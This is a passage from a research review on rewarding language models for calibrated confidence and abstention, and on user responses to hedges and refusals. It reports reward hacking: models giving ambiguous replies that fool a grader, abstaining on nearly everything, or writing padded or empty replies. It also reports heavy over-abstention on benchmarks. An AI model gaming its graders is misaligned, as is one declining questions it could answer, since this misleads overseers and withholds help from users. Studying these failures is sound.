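The second part is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81, but a wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. The score is a rescaled version of the earlier average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the best policy is to give the most likely answer and report the true chance that it is right. Whoever runs the model can set the threshold later and hide any answer whose confidence falls below it.

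The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. The probability that the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose to 0.90, from 0.79 with a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy didn't fall, at 39.5% against 36.1%. GPT-5, which the team had only asked for its confidence, scored 0.71 on the same probability. The comparison covers only the kind of problem the smaller model had trained on.

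The transfer to other subjects was weaker than the paper suggests. On SimpleQA, the same measure rose from 0.56 to 0.70, a real gain for a model trained only on mathematics. The paper describes the model's calibration on SimpleQA as comparable to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its calibration error of 0.459 is close to Gemini's 0.451, but Grok-4's is 0.307 and GPT-5's is 0.098. The small model also got only 5.8% of the questions right. If it had stated 6% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.055 instead of 0.341. It had become better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, but it was still badly overconfident about nearly all of them.

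An and Xu reward a cruder statement of confidence, "sure" or "unsure", and judge it without an answer key. Their method, FiSCoRe, samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. The model earns a point for saying "sure" with an answer from a group of five or more, or "unsure" with any other answer. If six answers name Astana, three Almaty and one Shymkent, then "Astana, sure" and "Almaty, unsure" both earn the point.

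A model could earn that point without knowing anything, by writing unusual wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". When An and Xu trained with this reward alone, the model abstained on almost everything. So they added a second reward for matching the answer key, which also helps when most of the ten samples agree on the same mistake. After Llama3-8B trained on one set of fill-in-the-blank questions, its share of right answers on TriviaQA, a different set of trivia, fell from 68.4% to 61.7%. With R-Tuning, it fell to 26.3%.

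### Checking answers against documents

All of these rewards need questions with short, known answers, which most requests to a chatbot don't have. Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, the method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaces the answer key with documents from the web:

1. The researchers take real chatbot requests that call for factual answers and collect up to ten web pages for each before training begins.
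2. During training the model writes a reply, and a search program picks the eight passages most relevant to it.
3. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole reply with those passages. The reward is 0 if anything in the reply contradicts them and 1 otherwise.

The judge now answers a narrower question than how good an answer seems, and it has the evidence in front of it, much as the EMBER annotators did when they graded hedged answers against a reference. For comparison, the team also trained a model on an LLM judge's marks out of ten for overall quality. The share of false claims in that model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, whereas training with the document check lowered it to 37.5%. In one example, correcting the factual error in a reply raised the quality judge's mark by only 0.1.

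"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. This is r = 1 on the three-valued scale, where no policy can score higher than abstaining on everything. The drift penalty prevents that outcome by keeping the model close to its starting point. Under the idealized formula for this kind of training, the probability of every acceptable reply rises by the same factor. Suppose a model starts out saying "Astana" 20% of the time, "Almaty" 75% and "I don't know" 5%. If training removed the wrong answer altogether, "Astana" and "I don't know" would keep their ratio of four to one and end up at 80% and 20%. On an obscure question that the model starts out getting right 1% of the time and declining 5% of the time, the same process would leave it abstaining five times out of six. The model never has to calculate p, because its original probabilities already reflect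 it.

After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the obscure questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Its overall share of right answers fell by less than 15% in relative terms. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% of the time on GPQA, up from 49.4%. When the prompt told it to guess, it did as well as before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

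The check looks only for contradictions, so it misses false claims that none of the retrieved passages mentions and false claims that a mistaken web page supports. A weak drift penalty also let the model score well with very short, uninformative replies, which rarely contradict anything. This happened in one set of runs with the penalty at 0.001, and tripling the penalty stopped it.

### Ambiguous replies

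A reward with separate values for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions needs a grader that can tell an abstention from an attempt, and the model will learn to exploit any weakness in that grader. Gao and colleagues saw this when they used a language model to sort replies into these three categories. The model in training drifted towards ambiguous replies, which the grader counted as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. Such replies avoid the penalty for errors, as hedged guesses do in a test that penalizes wrong answers.

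They fix this by having a program, rather than the language model, search each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and count any match as an abstention. The language model then grades only the remaining replies as right or wrong.

This closes the loophole but has a drawback. A reply such as "It could be Astana, though I don't know for certain" now earns the reward for abstaining, although it gives the user both the right answer and a fair warning. A plain "Astana" earns 1, so training will favour dropping the warning. "I think it's Astana" should still count as an answer, provided the phrase isn't on the program's list. The list therefore determines which expressions of doubt survive training, and it could still miss new evasive wordings.

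### Longer answers and larger models

Rewards for abstaining have worked best on short factual questions. Jha and colleagues couldn't get Granite to abstain with rewards alone on open-ended mathematics problems, where the model writes out a solution instead of choosing an option. Training can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes gives, and before training Granite had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems. Gao and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they used only a right-or-wrong reward in the first stage. Abstentions vanished, and the second stage couldn't bring them back.

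Jha and colleagues got around this by first training Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After that, the reward did produce abstentions on the mathematics problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers fell from 46% to 35%. Rewards alone, without the random abstentions, had raised right answers to 66%, so the model that learned to abstain got far fewer problems right. Replacing answers at random also teaches a model to decline questions it could have answered.

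A single verdict is too coarse for an answer with many claims, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Wu and colleagues had their model attach a confidence to each step of a written solution. They knew only whether the final answer was right, so they took the lowest confidence of any step as the confidence of the whole solution and based the reward on that. This gives the model a reason to assign its lowest confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. Multiplying the steps' confidences together instead let the model spread small doubts across many steps, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. With the lowest-step rule, the chance that a correct step got higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

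The document check has the best results on long answers. In biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 59.4% before training and 59.3% after, and its length-controlled win rate fell by less than a point. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents supported instead lowered the length-controlled rate from 54.7% to 42.2%, because the model learned to pad its answers with safe generalities. Training for factual accuracy therefore doesn't always lower approval from graders who like detail, but it can, depending on how the reward is designed.

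The main results in all six studies come from open models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Models this small get many questions wrong, so abstaining can prevent many errors while losing few right answers. A larger model that gets 90% of its questions right would gain less from abstaining, and would be more likely to withhold a correct answer when it did. Training on questions that a model usually gets right may also fail to teach it to abstain. In KARL, a model trained on easy questions, which it already got right about 90% of the time, abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

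None of the six studies documents a leading chatbot whose developer trained it this way. Two of them, TruthRL and the work on stated confidence, involve companies that build large models (Meta and ByteDance, respectively), but both report experiments on small open models, not products. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini are the most suggestive cases. Of the large models that Wu and colleagues tested on hard mathematics, only these two were clearly more accurate when they claimed to be more confident. A reward for honest confidence would produce that pattern, but so might other kinds of training.

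## How users and developers respond to admitted uncertainty

A model that abstains at the right times gives its users fewer false answers, but its developer also tracks ratings, usage and sales. If people dislike hearing "I don't know", the developer has a reason to train the model to stop abstaining. The developer's incentives therefore depend on how people react to a hedge or a refusal, and on whether their reaction to one answer affects their opinion of the whole product.

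### Hedges on medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant, and a fourth had no assistant. The researchers based the answers on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were right. Participants could also follow links or search the web. One group saw answers without hedges. In the other two groups with the assistant, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

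| | No assistant | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the assistant's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Participant's answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the assistant's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the assistant (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

People were less accurate with an assistant that was wrong half the time than with no assistant. First-person hedges restored most of the lost accuracy but also made people less willing to use the assistant. One participant called it "very non-committal in its answers". All four differences between first-person hedges and plain answers were statistically significant.

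Impersonal hedges did not lower people's wish to use the assistant, but the gain in accuracy was smaller and not statistically significant. People in that group agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the plain ones.

The hedges appeared at random, so people couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. They seem to have helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people searched the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. Checking is worthwhile when half the answers are wrong, but if the assistant had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly have wasted people's time.

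Hedged answers still had a lot of influence. Kim's participants agreed with 73.4% of the answers that had a first-person hedge, whereas players in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game almost never relied on answers hedged with "I'm not sure". The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kim's participants could check an answer before agreeing with it.

### Refusals compared with false answers

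For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people in the United States to rate replies to 18 general questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. Each person saw equal numbers of true and false answers. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals. Some refusals gave no reason, while others explained that the system had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

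People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They had some idea which answers were false, since they rated false answers 0.82 points lower than true ones for accuracy on a five-point scale. But they were only about 0.75 points less satisfied with false answers than with true ones, while they were roughly 1.6 points less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. By this measure, a false answer had about two-thirds of the advantage over a refusal that a true answer had.

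A developer who trained on these ratings would teach the model to guess even when the guess was certain to be wrong. Nahar and colleagues similarly caution against treating satisfaction as a stand-in for perceived accuracy in RLHF. However, their participants had no personal need for the answers and lost nothing by believing a false one. The refusals were also to questions that the models could answer, so participants may have found them unreasonable.

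Refusals had no measurable effect on people's opinion of the system as a whole. At the end, the five groups gave it similar ratings on 13 items covering trust, competence, usefulness and intention to use it again. With about 120 people in each group and one session of about 17 minutes, the study could easily have missed a small drop in ratings, and it couldn't show what happens after a month of refusals.

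The exception was people with a high need for closure, who dislike ambiguity and want definite answers. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users most likely to dislike refusals may also need them most.

People didn't think the system's other answers were more accurate when it refused some questions. They were right, because half of those answers were false in every group of the experiment. But a company whose model answers only when it is fairly sure can't assume that users will notice.

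### Giving a reason and a place to look

A bare "I don't know" doesn't help the user find the answer. A more useful abstention might read, "Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty in the 1990s, and I'm not sure what the new capital is called now. The government's website will have the current name." The doubt is reasonable, since Astana was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. The reply still rules out Almaty, the most likely wrong answer, and tells the user where to find the right one.

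Nahar and colleagues tested only the first part, giving a reason for the refusal. When people saw two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When people saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. Even refusals that gave a reason scored far below false answers.

The researchers had also invented the reasons and assigned them to questions, so people were approving of explanations that had nothing to do with why the system had refused. Training a model on that approval could teach it to give a plausible reason for every refusal, whether or not the reason is true.

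There is less evidence on telling people where to look. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports the views of people who used AVA, a policy and development research assistant. One user said "I don't know" was "half of the answer" because it told them something about the evidence. Another wanted the assistant to behave like an honest colleague and direct people to somewhere that could help. One suggestion was to replace "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this", which sounds friendlier but gives the user less information and implies that the answer may come later.

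In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, each answer came with links. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 11 said the assistant's uncertainty led them to check the links, and 13 said it led them to search for themselves. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a hedge can lead some people to check a source if one is easily available.

### Users who see themselves as experts

Abstaining can also make people more willing to take the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI adviser. The adviser commented on every decision for one group and on only some for the other, whose participants knew that it advised selectively. The researchers chose the silent decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same for both groups.

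When an adviser sometimes declined to give a recommendation, people who considered themselves experts became more likely to accept its advice, while other people tended to become less likely to. The researchers attribute this to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgment. Abstention spares confident users that effort, but it leaves unsure users to decide without help. The self-rated experts accepted less of the advice over repeated decisions, even though it was always sound, and abstention slowed this decline.

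"Expert" here means only that people saw themselves that way, and people who rated their knowledge highly in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were not clearly better at spotting errors. A company whose model abstained less often for self-described beginners might please them, but it would also give more guesses to the people least sure of their own judgment.

An assistant that always answers can make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Some participants without AI declined to answer. Almost none with AI did, whether they asked for the advice or saw it automatically. People with AI were correct roughly one-third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalizing errors made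 people with AI decline more often, but still much less often than people without it.

The experiment gave participants deliberately wrong advice, so the drop in accuracy doesn't apply to ordinary use. It also didn't include an AI that abstained, so it can't show that abstaining would have restored people's caution. But participants became more confident as they became less accurate, a harm that satisfaction ratings don't measure.

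### How often models decline

The refusal rates in the user experiments were 11% and 22%, and some models decline far more often on difficult questions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database. Each question asked for a short overview of one subject, including three specific facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children.

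An answer earned one point for each correct fact, up to three, and an abstention earned one point. Published scores include a small adjustment for difficulty. The third column below is calculated from the published rates and treats abstentions as giving no facts.

| Model | Questions declined | Requested facts given correctly | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 63% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 61% | 61.3% |
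| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 40% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 33% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 49% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 30% | 46.2% |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness. They recommend "constructive abstention", which gives users guidance on finding reliable information themselves. They didn't test how users would respond to it.

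Of the two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini gave more of the requested facts correctly (49%, compared with 33% for GPT-5-mini), but it also got more wrong or left them out of an answer (51%, compared with 17%). Their published scores are nearly equal only because an abstention earns a third of full marks. GPT-4.1-mini would lead by about 15 points if abstaining earned no credit, and GPT-5-mini would lead by about 10 if it earned half credit.

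A model that declines more questions doesn't always get fewer right. Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B, two small open models, each wrote a recognisable description of the subject for 38.8% of questions. Llama declined 31% of the questions, while Gemma declined under 3% and described the subject wrongly about twice as often.

These figures come from deliberately obscure questions and from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often models decline to answer in ordinary conversation. The benchmark also doesn't check whether a model could have answered the questions it declined.

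### What developers report

OpenAI's guidelines for its models, called the Model Spec, rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. As Kalai and colleagues point out in their summary for OpenAI, the guidelines also rank indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong.

The participants in Nahar's study preferred a wrong answer to no answer, so a developer that followed their ratings would violate the Model Spec. But because the Model Spec sets no particular penalty for errors, a model that very rarely abstains could still comply.

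Companies report errors in different ways. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and risks, gives separate shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on SimpleQA. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the net score. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's late-2025 launch announcement for Gemini 3 as their example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure.

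The net score alone does not show how often a model abstains. A net score of 20 could come from a model that gets 60% right and 40% wrong, or from one that gets 20% right and declines to answer the rest.

Leaderboards have only partly changed how they score uncertainty since Kalai's review of June 2025. Artificial Analysis gives hallucination some weight in its overall ranking, and KGHaluBench awards partial credit for abstaining, but neither states its scoring rule in the question. In April 2026 Kalai and colleagues still presented open rubrics as a proposal and named no leaderboard that had adopted them.

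### Whether declining drives users away

The commercial argument against abstaining is that a dissatisfied user can switch to another assistant in seconds. One user in *Learning from AVA* described what they would do if the assistant kept saying it didn't know: "I'm just going to go and use Google". People also want to use an assistant less when it hedges in the first person, and they report low satisfaction with refusals, which both support this argument.

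A company might see the harm from abstaining more clearly than the harm from guessing. In an invented example, two assistants each know the answers to 70 of a user's 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 30. The other guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong, but the user notices only a quarter of the errors. She sees 30 failures from the assistant that declines and 6 from the one that guesses. If she leaves over visible failures, she will choose the assistant that gave her 24 wrong answers, and the company's usage figures will count her choice as a success.

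This argument is weaker when users discover errors or are harmed by them. On questions about drug doses or contracts, one of the 24 errors could do more harm than all 30 refusals. Nahar and colleagues suggest that general chatbots should balance reliability against perceived usefulness, while clinical, legal and security tools may need to refuse whenever the evidence is insufficient. They argue that dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify making a system refuse less.

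Too much advice can also drive users away. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2022 field study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists using AI tools. In two of the three departments, radiologists stopped using the tools' recommendations because weighing them against their own judgment took too much work. An AI tool sold to professionals may keep its customers longer if it gives no advice when it has little to add.

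These experiments measured intentions and ratings in single sessions, so they don't show whether users would actually leave. Only two measured whether people wanted to use the system again, and their results differ. Kim's participants wanted to use the hedging assistant less, while refusals made no clear difference in Nahar's study. Kim's assistant hedged half of its answers and Nahar's refused at most 22% of the questions, so people may mind uncertainty only when it is frequent. But the studies also differed in their questions and in what the assistant said, so comparing them can't establish how much uncertainty people will accept.
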